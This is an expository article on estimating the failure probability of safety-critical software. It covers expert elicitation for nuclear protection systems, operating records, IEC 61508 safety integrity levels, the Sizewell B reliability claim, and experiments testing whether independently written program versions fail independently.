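Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on the NRC report, printed two of the experts' answers in *Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability and Experienced Data*. Both experts estimated how likely medium V&V is to catch a new defect in the requirements of a simple program. The first gave a best guess of 68%, with a range of 47% to 89%, and the second gave a best guess of 87%, with a range of 82% to 92%. Their best guesses imply that V&V would miss 32% of the defects according to the first expert and 13% according to the second. A true rate between 82% and 89% would fall within both ranges, but if the first expert's best guess were correct, the true rate would be 14 percentage points below the second expert's range.

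The experts differed much more about older defects. In one case, three of them put the chance that good V&V would catch such a defect at 85%, 80% and 75%, while two others put it at 30% and 12%. They differed even more about how many defects people introduce. For medium-quality work in the requirements phase, their middle estimates ranged from 0.012 to 4 defects per function point, which works out to between 0.6 and 200 defects in a program of 50 function points.

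The NRC team examined how much this disagreement mattered by dropping the two answers furthest from the average. The chance of catching new defects then changed by less than 2% in every phase. The number of defects introduced fell by 21% in the testing phase and by 59% in the installation phase. For older defects, the team also split the experts into a more optimistic and a less optimistic group:

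| Chance of catching an older defect | All experts | Optimistic group | Less optimistic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 46% | 73% | 31% |
| Implementation | 48% | 70% | 35% |
| Testing | 70% | 87% | 62% |
| Installation | 70% | 81% | 38% |

The base case leaves about 3.8 defects with the optimists' averages and 9.5 with the other group's. The pooled figure of 5.3 matches neither group's opinion.

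When Lee and colleagues dropped the outlying answers for every quantity at once, the estimate for LOCS fell from 6.0 remaining defects to 4.3, and its standard deviation fell from 8.6 to 5.0. They describe such results as less uncertain, but discarding outliers adds no information about the software. Each question had at most seven answers, so the two outliers could easily have included the best one. Removing them also risks making the ranges too narrow, which people's estimates tend to be anyway.

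### Updating on published removal rates

The NRC team then revised the experts' detection probabilities using three removal rates from Capers Jones's 2008 handbook, *Applied Software Measurement*. The team matched 98% to good V&V, 93% to medium and 85% to poor.

The team described each detection probability with a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, can be read as the numbers of defects that V&V has caught and missed. The distribution's average is α/(α + β). For medium V&V in the requirements phase of a medium-sized program, the experts' pooled opinion had an α of about 2.98 and a β of about 1.43, which gives an average of 68%. The team revised this average to 72% by counting the published 93% as a single observation, which added 0.93 to α and 0.07 to β. Subtracting the added observation recovers the experts' original averages for good and poor V&V.

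| V&V in the requirements phase | Experts alone | Published rate | After updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 98% | 82% |
| Medium | 68% | 93% | 72% |
| Poor | 37% | 85% | 52% |

The experts' estimate for good V&V had the weight of about seven observations, so adding the handbook's figure as one more hardly changed it. Their estimate for poor V&V had the weight of only about two, so the handbook supplied nearly a third of the final estimate. This narrowed the gap between good and poor V&V, which the exercise set out to measure, from 43 percentage points to 30.

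The published rates should have had even less influence than this. Jones's figures give the share of defects that a project removes over its whole development, as the NRC report acknowledges in a footnote, but the team used them as the share that V&V catches in a single phase. If each of five phases has a 41% chance of catching a requirements defect, together they catch it 93% of the time, so the handbook figure, converted to a single-phase rate, would have pulled the experts' 68% down. It would be fairer to compare the 93% with the 96% of defects caught over the whole base case. Catching 93% of the 144 defects would leave about ten, nearly twice the network's 5.3.

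The match between rates and quality levels is also doubtful. The 98% and 93% come from organisations at the top two levels of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level rating of how disciplined a company's processes are (the 98% group also used the Six Sigma quality programme). The 85% comes from "spiral" development, in which a team builds a program in repeated cycles, which does not imply poor V&V. The team did not know how many projects each rate covered, so it counted each rate as a single observation. As with the Bosch modules, any undiscovered defects make the rates look too high.

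### The defects that two projects recorded

The network's estimates imply that people caught far more defects in the two real systems than reviewers and testers reported during development. For LOCS, the network's averages imply that people introduced about 121 defects and caught about 115, but the NRC team's list of reported defects has nine. For the Korean prototype, the network implies that people caught about 124 defects before installation, but the list has 33.

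The nine LOCS defects could mean that V&V missed most defects or that it caught nearly all of them. If people introduced 121 defects, V&V caught only 7% of them and 112 remain. If V&V caught 95%, as the network implies, people introduced only nine or ten and probably none remain. Developers may have fixed many defects without reporting them, in which case the list is weak evidence either way. It is also uncertain what to count, because three sets of tests on the whole of LOCS recorded 84 software anomalies, but only eight involved its safety system.

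The team used the two lists to revise the number of defects introduced per function point, which lowered the figures considerably. But the calculation gave each system the weight of a single function point, when one had 41 and the other 56, so this large mismatch moved the estimates less than it should have. The network's figures of 121 and 115 for LOCS already include this revision.

### What protection systems have done in service

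To study failures in real use, the NRC team collected operating experience from several countries. A demand here is an occasion when the system had to shut down the reactor or, in a few cases, a test of that function.

| System | Demands | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core protection calculators (US) | 113 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Eagle 21 (US) | 459 | 0 | 0.002 |
| SPIN 1300 (France) | about 500 | 0 | 0.002 |
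| Korean plants | 25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| TELEPERM XS (worldwide) | 3,360 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Diesel generator load sequencers (US) | unknown | 1 | – |

The last column is calculated as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of demands without a failure. This formula assumes that all failure probabilities were equally likely before any demands. Neither the Korean systems nor TELEPERM XS has failed, and the Korean systems look over a hundred times worse only because they have had far fewer demands. The original source gives a rounder figure of 3,400 demands for TELEPERM XS.

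The team summarised US experience as one failure in 1,072 demands, but that figure appears to include 500 French demands by mistake. The two American reactor protection systems had 113 and 459 demands, a total of 572. The worldwide total of 4,957 therefore includes the French demands twice and should be 4,457.

The single failure doesn't belong with those demands anyway. It happened in 1994 at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, during a test of a load sequencer, which connects safety equipment to an emergency diesel generator in stages. The 572 demands were all on other kinds of equipment, and nobody knew how many demands such sequencers had met, so "one in 1,072" isn't the failure rate of any kind of equipment.

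Some of the demand counts are estimates too. A group of Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned shutdowns in about 544 reactor-years, and reactors using Eagle 21 accounted for 111 of those years. Assuming that the shutdowns were evenly spread, the team counted 377 of them as demands on Eagle 21. Software can also contain errors that haven't caused a failure in the operating record. An incident report on the core protection calculators described a design error in how the software handled failed sensors, though none of the shutdowns in the record had failed because of it.

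If all these systems had the same failure probability, 4,457 demands without a failure would show, by the 3/p rule, that it is below about one in 1,500 at 95% confidence. Since they are different programs from different makers, the team instead fitted a distribution that lets the probability vary from system to system. It left out the Turkey Point failure because there was no demand count. The average failure probability is 5.5 in 10,000 demands, or about one in 1,800, but the median is only about one in 34,000. The 90% range runs from about one in 1.75 million to one in 690, a factor of 2,500, which is wide enough to be consistent with nearly any opinion about the reliability of protection software.

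### Why this record cannot test the experts

The network's last step needs the average probability that one remaining defect causes a failure on a demand. The NRC team had no direct evidence for this number, so it worked backwards from the operating record. It assumed that the base case, with its 5.3 remaining defects, represents the protection software now in service, and divided the failure probability from the record by the number of defects:

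failure probability per defect ≈ 0.00055 / 5.3 ≈ 0.0001

It then multiplied this figure by the defects remaining in each real system. LOCS, with 6.0 defects, came out at about six failures in 10,000 demands, and the Korean prototype, with 9.9, at about 9.5 in 10,000. Written as one formula, the calculation is

failure probability of a system = failure probability from the record × (defects left in that system / defects left in the base case)

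The experts' figures affect both numbers in the brackets, so an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out. If V&V were much worse than the experts believe, and typical protection software contained 53 defects instead of 5.3, the probability per defect would come out ten times smaller and the network's estimate for typical software would still be 5.5 failures in 10,000. The two camps that disagreed about older defects would also get this answer, one with 3.8 defects and the other with 9.5. The network's estimate for typical software therefore had to match the operating record, however well or badly calibrated the experts were.

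The comparison between systems does survive. According to the network, the Korean prototype should fail nearly twice as often as typical protection software, and a long enough record could show this to be wrong. But telling 9.5 failures in 10,000 from 5.5 in 10,000, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take roughly 50,000 demands. That is more than ten times the whole record above, and no plant had even installed the prototype. (Estimates of how often whole reactors have accidents are easier to check, because some reactors have had them.)

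The comparison also depends on how large typical protection software is. The NRC team put it at 50 function points after a rough count of one input, one piece of logic and one output. If the typical size were closer to 500, the base case would contain about 15 times as many defects, and the estimate for LOCS would drop from about one failure in 1,700 demands to about one in 25,000. The researchers could count the lines of code in the Korean prototype, but different ways of converting them into function points still gave sizes from 42 to 120, and estimates of between 7 and 30 remaining defects.

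The team disclosed the backwards calculation, called its results a demonstration, and warned regulators not to base decisions on them. It recommended that later users replace the experts' opinions with a manufacturer's own development records. Those records could provide a real test of the experts' estimates if the experts gave their detection probabilities first and somebody then counted, for each phase, how many faults V&V had caught and how many were found later.

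### Replacing the experts with human-error rates

*A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes BAHAMAS, a method designed to work with very little data about the software itself. The researchers, at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh, reasoned that software faults come from human mistakes during development, and that engineers already have methods for estimating how often people make mistakes. They chose the technique for human error-rate prediction, which had been in use for over 50 years. For development of medium quality, it gave an error probability of about 3 in 10,000 for setting the requirements and 23 in 10,000 for developing the software.

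A Bayesian network combines these error rates into a probability that the system contains faults, and BAHAMAS converts that into a probability of failure:

failure probability = probability of faults × φ

The factor φ has the same role as the NRC team's failure probability per defect, and Shorthill and colleagues calculated it the same way. They divided a failure probability for typical protection software, taken from the operating record, by the probability of faults in a typical system. If the human-error rates are all ten times too low, φ will be about ten times too high, and the errors will again cancel.

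In their worked example, one component of a digital shutdown system, the cancellation is complete. They had no specific information about how the component's makers had developed it, so they assumed the process was the same as for typical software. This makes the probability of faults the same on both sides, so the formula returns the failure probability that was put into it, whatever the error rates are.

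That starting figure came from the NRC team's data, which Shorthill and colleagues give as 4,457 demands with no failures. Before looking at the data, they assumed that failure probabilities cluster around one in 10,000, the limit for the strictest safety integrity level. After updating on the data, they estimated an average of two failures in 10,000 demands for typical protection software. The NRC team's average from the same demands was 2.7 times as high because it used a different statistical model.

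## Twelve assessors judging one safety system

Shorthill and colleagues started from one failure in 10,000 demands because that is the limit for the strictest safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment in many industries, defines four of these levels, each ten times as strict as the one before. The levels limit the probability of failure on demand for equipment that acts only when needed, such as a shutdown system, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously.

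| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Demands without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300,000 |

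The last column comes from an annex to the standard, reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). It applies to software that already has a history of use. The numbers are what the 3/p rule requires for the lower limit of each band, which is ten times what it requires for the upper limit.

### Failure rates attached to lists of techniques

For new software, IEC 61508 lists techniques that developers should use at each safety integrity level (SIL), such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal proof. According to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion among safety engineers, software in practice gets a rating called its systematic capability, which rises as developers use more of the listed techniques. This rating isn't a failure rate. Software with a rating of 3 may be used in a SIL 3 safety function.

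Bishop (2005) argues in *SILs and Software* that there is no technical basis for inferring a failure rate from the use of the right techniques, even though the function has a numerical target, and that such a link could hold only on average. One reason is that programs differ in size. Good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per thousand lines of code, which is three faults in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program. The same techniques can hardly give both programs the same failure rate.

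Bishop illustrates the gap with a real program of 200,000 lines whose developers followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend in discoveries suggested that 20 to 40 remained, of which one or two were dangerous. Bishop turned these estimates into a failure rate with a worst-case formula:

failure rate ≤ N / (e × T)

Here N is the number of faults left, T is the hours of testing under realistic conditions, and e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures often would probably have shown up during testing, and one that causes them very rarely does little harm. The worst fault lies in between, and on average it adds 1/(e × T) to the failure rate. After 1,060 hours of final testing, one dangerous fault could cause a dangerous failure every 2,880 hours, and two could cause one every 1,440 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between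 dangerous failures.

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours, and seven more faults appeared, none of them dangerous. That is too short a run to show whether the program met SIL 1, because even a program that missed SIL 1 by a wide margin could easily have run that long without a dangerous fault appearing. Bishop's conclusion that the program fell short depends on the estimate of how many dangerous faults remained. The program was still good enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the harm from a dangerous failure.

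Railways have a much longer record. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, recalls that when railway engineers adopted SILs, the link between techniques and failure rates rested only on the opinion of the experts who wrote the standards. Short later added up the running time of train-control units and four makes of signalling equipment, all at SIL 4, and got about 710 million hours with no accidents caused by their failure. By the 3/p rule, the accident rate is below about four per billion hours at 95% confidence.

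That is reassuring about accidents, but the SIL 4 band limits unsafe failures, and many of those cause no accident. A signal that wrongly shows green does no harm if no train is coming, and may go unnoticed. Short knew of two or three unsafe failures from first-hand accounts. The hours are also rough, because Short estimated most of them from manufacturers' data sheets by assuming steady sales. Even a perfect count could not have justified separate bands for SIL 3 and SIL 4, because the railway software standard prescribes the same techniques for both.

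Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also requires more rigorous work on more critical software, but it includes a warning that reaching a given software level does not imply a failure rate. It gives no credit to models that predict reliability from development data, on the grounds that they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor agree, and also distrust predictions from test runs. Their example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter overflows. It could work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run.

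Aviation engineers have a numerical target for catastrophic failures, and they check it against the fleet's service record years later. A nuclear regulator who needs a failure probability before a reactor starts can't wait for a service record and usually has to ask experts.

### The experiment

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe an experiment with 12 such experts from several European countries. All of them were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them. They judged the probability of failure on demand of one safety function, taken from a case study that a European nuclear research project had published. They gave their judgements in four phases:

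1. after a 20-minute presentation on the system and how its makers had implemented the function;
2. after asking for more information, which the organisers gave to each expert individually if they had it;
3. after a presentation to the whole group of everything that individuals had received;
4. after a "Delphi" phase, named after a method of repeated estimates with feedback, in which the experts could discuss their decisions with one another.

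Three of the experts gave the system a very high failure probability. The rest were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, meaning that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. But their beliefs implied an average failure probability of 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

These two figures are compatible. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure probability is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.073. The assessor is 90% confident in SIL 2, but the average failure probability is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.073 = 0.01. Nearly three quarters of that average comes from the 10% chance of being wrong.

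Nobody knew the system's true failure probability, so the experiment cannot show whether 90% confidence was too high. It tests whether each person's probabilities are consistent with each other (coherence), not whether they are calibrated. Knowing the true value would have helped only a little, because everyone who was 90% confident in the same claim about the same system would have been right or wrong together. Bloomfield and colleagues use the results mainly to argue that experts' beliefs about failure probabilities are skewed, with a long tail toward high values.

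The 90% also excludes the three doubters, a quarter of the experts. If they gave the system no chance of meeting SIL 2, averaging all twelve experts equally would reduce the confidence to about 68%. If they also put the failure probability at one in ten, the average failure probability across all twelve would be about 0.03, well inside SIL 1. The NRC team faced the same problem when it dropped the answers furthest from the average. In both cases, nobody had outcomes that could show which experts to keep.

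### Best guesses and averages

The average matters because it is the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act. If f(p) describes how strongly an assessor believes in each possible failure probability p, then

chance of failure on the next demand = ∫ p f(p) dp

which is the average of p. An assessor's best guess is usually the most likely value instead, where f(p) peaks. The two differ when beliefs are lopsided, as they tend to be for small probabilities, since a failure probability of 0.003 cannot be much lower in absolute terms but could be far higher.

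Bloomfield and colleagues represented such beliefs with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. If that curve has its centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ, then

peak = exp(μ − σ²), average = exp(μ + σ²/2), and so average / peak = exp(1.5 σ²)

With no uncertainty, the average and the peak are the same. As σ grows, the average quickly moves away from the peak. The table uses their example of a belief whose peak stays at 0.003, around the middle of SIL 2.

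| Spread (σ) | Confidence in SIL 2 or better | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 99% | 0.004 |
| 0.63 | 90% | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 67% | 0.010 |
| 1.20 | 42% | 0.026 |

Once confidence falls below about 67%, the average moves into SIL 1, although the best guess hasn't changed. The 67% comes from setting the average equal to the limit of 0.01. The average is then 3.3 times the peak, which requires σ to be about 0.90. The limit then lies σ²/2 above the centre of the bell curve. That is σ/2, or 0.45, standard deviations, and about 67% of a bell curve lies below that point.

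This is awkward for IEC 61508, parts of which require 70% confidence in data on hardware failures and operating history. In this example, an assessor with 70% confidence in SIL 2 would have an average probability of failure on demand of 0.009, barely inside SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues think the example also supports safety assessors' common practice of treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. The spread that gives 67% confidence in SIL 2 gives 99.9% confidence in SIL 1 or better.

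The experiment suggests that even the log-normal example may be too optimistic. At 90% confidence, the example's average failure probability is about 0.005, but the nine experts' average was 0.01. Either their beliefs peaked somewhere else or they gave more weight to very high failure probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some calculations with another lopsided distribution, the gamma, but assessors have little evidence for any particular shape far into the tail.

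### The worst case behind a percentage

An assessor may be willing to give only one percentage, such as "I am 99% sure that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000". Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest chance of failure on the next demand that this statement allows. Suppose the assessor is 1 − x sure that the failure probability is below y, which leaves a doubt of x. There are two steps:

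1. If the claim is true, the failure probability is at most y. The worst case puts it right at y, which contributes (1 − x) × y to the average.
2. If the claim is false, nothing that the assessor said limits the failure probability. The worst case is a system that fails every time, which contributes x × 1.

Adding these gives

chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For the nine experts, x is 0.1 and y is 0.01, so the limit is 0.109. Their 90% confidence in SIL 2 is therefore not enough on its own to guarantee even SIL 1.

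Suppose a plant needs protection software that fails on at most one demand in 1,000. A common approach is to aim for a claim ten times stronger, one in 10,000, and rely on the margin to cover any doubt. If x is the probability that the stronger claim is wrong, this works in the worst case only if x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x is no more than 0.001. So x can be at most about 0.0009, and the assessor has to be about 99.91% sure of the stronger claim. Strengthening the claim further helps very little, because an assessor would need to be 99.9% sure even of a claim that the software never fails.

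Nobody could show that an assessor was calibrated at this level. By the 3/p rule, the assessor would have to make over 3,000 claims, all true, before we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.09% of the assessor's claims are false. Confirming each claim would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. For a target of one in 100,000, the required confidence is over 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would state such a figure or that anyone would believe them.

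The worst case is extreme, because few systems that pass a basic check will fail on every demand. If an assessor could be certain that the failure probability was at most one in 100, which is 100 times the claimed one in 10,000, then 91% confidence in the claim would be enough for the plant's target. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit but warn that it is harder to defend. A one in 1,000 doubt about the limit would by itself account for all the failure probability that the target allows.

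Testing is a better answer because high failure probabilities are the easiest to rule out. One assessor put a 10% chance on a failure probability of 0.073. A system that bad would pass 100 realistic tests only about once in 2,000 tries, so if the system passes them all, Bayes' theorem reduces the 10% to less than 0.01%. The assessor's mean failure probability falls from 0.01 to 0.003. A hundred tests provide very little evidence for a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000, but they can remove most of the risk that comes from the claim being badly wrong.

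### The tenfold reduction at Sizewell B

British regulators had to make this kind of judgement about Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk. Its primary protection system runs on computers, and its secondary system is wired without them. The government said in 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*) that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not let the software operate until the reactor's owner had made an acceptable safety case. The Independent reported a warning from the British Computer Society that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable.

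The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) describes how the reliability claim for Sizewell B's software was lowered. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that protection software could claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 if its makers fully met a demanding set of requirements. It did not think anyone could demonstrate one in 100,000. Sizewell B's software finally had to meet a figure of one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute this tenfold reduction in claimed reliability to doubts about the quality of the software's development.

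The reactor could tolerate a weaker claim because it also had the secondary system, which had to meet one in 10,000. But it is hard to say whether a factor of ten was the right allowance for those doubts. In the worst case, it is enough only if the assessors were 99.91% sure of the original figure. With a log-normal belief that peaks at 0.3 times the original figure, as in the example above, about 23% confidence is enough. Which figure applies depends on how bad the software might be if the assessors were wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing a claim by at least two whole SILs, a factor of 100, if it rests only on a qualitative argument about the development process.

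The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. They based this on the quality of its development, analysis of the finished product and some testing. Other experts wanted tests that imitated real demands in realistic proportions, to support the same figure statistically and with greater confidence. Reaching 99% confidence would have taken about 4,600 demands without a failure, or 16 days of testing at the roughly five minutes per test that the Sizewell B test equipment needed. Confirming a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands with the same confidence would have taken 160 days.

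The running time is modest for a nuclear power station, though a realistic simulator and a reliable check of every result would have added to the cost. The committee found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. It also called the Sizewell B work very expensive for the modest reliability the regulator accepted. In its current guidance, ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still tells inspectors that reliability claims should account for novelty and uncertainty.

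### Why assessors rarely learn how good they are

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychological research and identified conditions that seem necessary for experience to make assessors better at these judgements. A person needs to see a large and fair sample of similar problems, find out the right answers, and have information that helps to predict them. Chess players and designers of electrical circuits get this kind of feedback. An assessor who says that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have seen several similar systems that convincingly achieved that rate.

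Strigini imagines an expert who has judged twenty products over a career and said that each was very unlikely to cause an accident in the next 50 years. None has caused one so far, but this is weak evidence that the expert judges risk well. Suppose the expert gave each product at most a 1% chance of an accident over the 50 years, and the true chance was 10%. The probability that all twenty would still have clean records after ten years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the expert would probably feel vindicated despite underestimating the risk by a factor of ten.

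A long history with a few products doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, calculated how much the record of earlier products should raise confidence in a new one from the same family. The increase was modest, even when none of the earlier products had failed, because nobody knows how much reliability varies within the family, and finding out requires many products. An assessor who has followed two systems for twenty years still knows very little about how different a third might be.

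Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and Strigini cites the explanation that they make frequent forecasts, soon see the results, and receive scores that affect their pay. Without such feedback, expertise does not seem to protect people from overconfidence. In a 1976 experiment that Strigini describes, expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could be raised before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits of both groups.

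The twelve assessors also split into two groups. Strigini argues that experts are more believable when they say a system will miss a very strict target than when they say it will meet one, which is a reason to take the three doubters seriously. Experts have probably seen systems fall short, whereas hardly anyone has watched a system long enough to see it succeed. This argument is weaker for SIL 2 than for one failure in a billion hours, since a few hundred demands can show whether a system fails more than once in 100. Strigini recommends having experts criticise each other's evidence and reasoning instead of just combining their conclusions, so it would be useful to ask the doubters what they had noticed about the system.

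Strigini also suggests testing experts on easier problems of the same kind, on the principle that someone who fails at those shouldn't be trusted with harder ones. Organisers could repeat the twelve-expert experiment with, say, thirty systems of modest reliability that engineers can test thoroughly. About 300 demands without a failure would support a SIL 2 claim at 95% confidence, and bad systems would usually fail long before that. Organisers could then check the experts' 90% claims against thirty outcomes. Poor results would be a strong reason to ignore the same experts' opinions about one failure in 10,000, though good results would not prove that they could judge it.

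## Independent versions and formal proof: two strong claims put to the test

Engineers don't always need an assessor's direct judgment to arrive at a failure probability far lower than any they could test. They can have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by voting, or they can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. The size of the estimated reliability gain then usually comes from an assumption instead of an expert's percentage. Researchers have tested both the assumption that separately written versions fail independently and the assumption that a proved program has no faults.

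### How much a small correlation costs

Suppose two versions of the plant's shutdown software each fail on one demand in 1,000, and either can shut the plant down. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Assuming independence is attractive to anyone paying for tests, because supporting the one-in-a-million figure directly by testing would take three million failure-free demands, instead of 3,000 for each version.

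If the failures are correlated, the multiplication no longer works. When each version fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ (0 for independence, 1 if they always fail together), then

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both fail, per million demands | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 times |
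| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the two versions' failures removes over 90% of the gain, because the second version then fails on about 1.1% of the demands on which the first fails, instead of the 0.1% expected if failures were independent. Nobody would notice this correlation in a few thousand tests, because the first version would fail only a few times. The same arithmetic applies whenever somebody multiplies probabilities, including those of leaf claims in an AI system's safety case.

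Teams that never communicate can still produce correlated failures, because some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the models that explain this. Suppose 99% of demands are so easy that no version fails on them, and every version has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each version then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one demand in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than independence predicts. In general,

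chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of the difficulties

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. An assessor who knows both failure probabilities exactly therefore still needs to know the covariance, which is even harder to judge.

### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling. Some advocates argued that voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and so cheaper to check.

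Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program that reads radar data, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 yes-or-no results with those of a separate reference program. They counted a crash or a single wrong result as a failure.

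Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times. The average was about 700 failures per million tests.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated how often at least two versions should fail on the same input:

1. The chance that no version fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).
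2. The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of p × P₀ / (1 − p) over the 27 versions.
3. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that if versions failed independently, a million tests would produce about 127 coincident failures. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so their result was about 100 standard deviations too high. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

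Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Versions that failed together often came from different universities, so having the same teacher doesn't fully explain the shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

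Knight and Leveson also listed how many inputs defeated two versions, three versions and so on. Averaging over every possible pair and trio of versions gives the reliability gain that survived:

| | Observed failures per million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| Both versions of a pair | 13 | 0.4 |

Voting among three versions therefore reduced failures 19-fold on average, whereas it would have reduced them about 640-fold if the versions had failed independently. A 19-fold reduction is still a large gain for most purposes, but an estimate that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

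The students did estimate the reliability of their own programs. Their 21 answers ranged from 0.75 to 1, with a median of 0.95. Fifteen were 0.98 or lower, although even the worst program succeeded on 99% of the tests, so those students were too pessimistic if they meant the share of inputs handled correctly. If they meant the chance that their program contained no faults, the median of 95% was far too optimistic, because only six of the 27 programs (22%) passed every test. Knight and Leveson read the answers the first way and concluded that most of the programs were better than the students thought.

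### The critics' objections

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of the technique, and his former students. Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that Avizienis had predicted only a "low probability" of similar errors, without giving a number. The experiment could therefore refute the independence that some engineers assumed in their calculations, but it could not show that Avizienis's prediction was badly calibrated.

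Avizienis and colleagues argued that the students had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The best evidence on this point came from a NASA-led experiment whose team included one of the critics. The team ran 20 programs, written using a method closely related to the critics', on 921,000 inputs. The results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and groups of three on 0.02%, a 30-fold reduction.

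The critics also cited their own study of six versions in six programming languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But they hadn't measured how often versions failed on the same input, which makes a voting system fail whether or not the faults are identical. Testing after acceptance found only five more faults, and these also included an identical pair. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, the versions' failures become more alike as testing removes faults.

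Another objection concerned the definition of failure. If two versions out of three are wrong in different ways, the vote has no majority and the system can avoid acting on a wrong answer. This matters for the Swedish signalling system, which turns the lights red whenever its two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which has to keep working has failed if it gives no answer. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as a critic had suggested, and the outcome was the same.

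The critics were right that one small program written by students cannot represent all software. Knight and Leveson had said the same in their original conclusions, and they recommended only that engineers not rely on independence when lives are at stake.

### A gain that differs from one experiment to the next

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several versions are more reliable than a single good one and worth their cost in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, agree that some gain is well established but report no consensus on its size.

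AI coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed in a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would have been expected, but Ron and colleagues counted 429.

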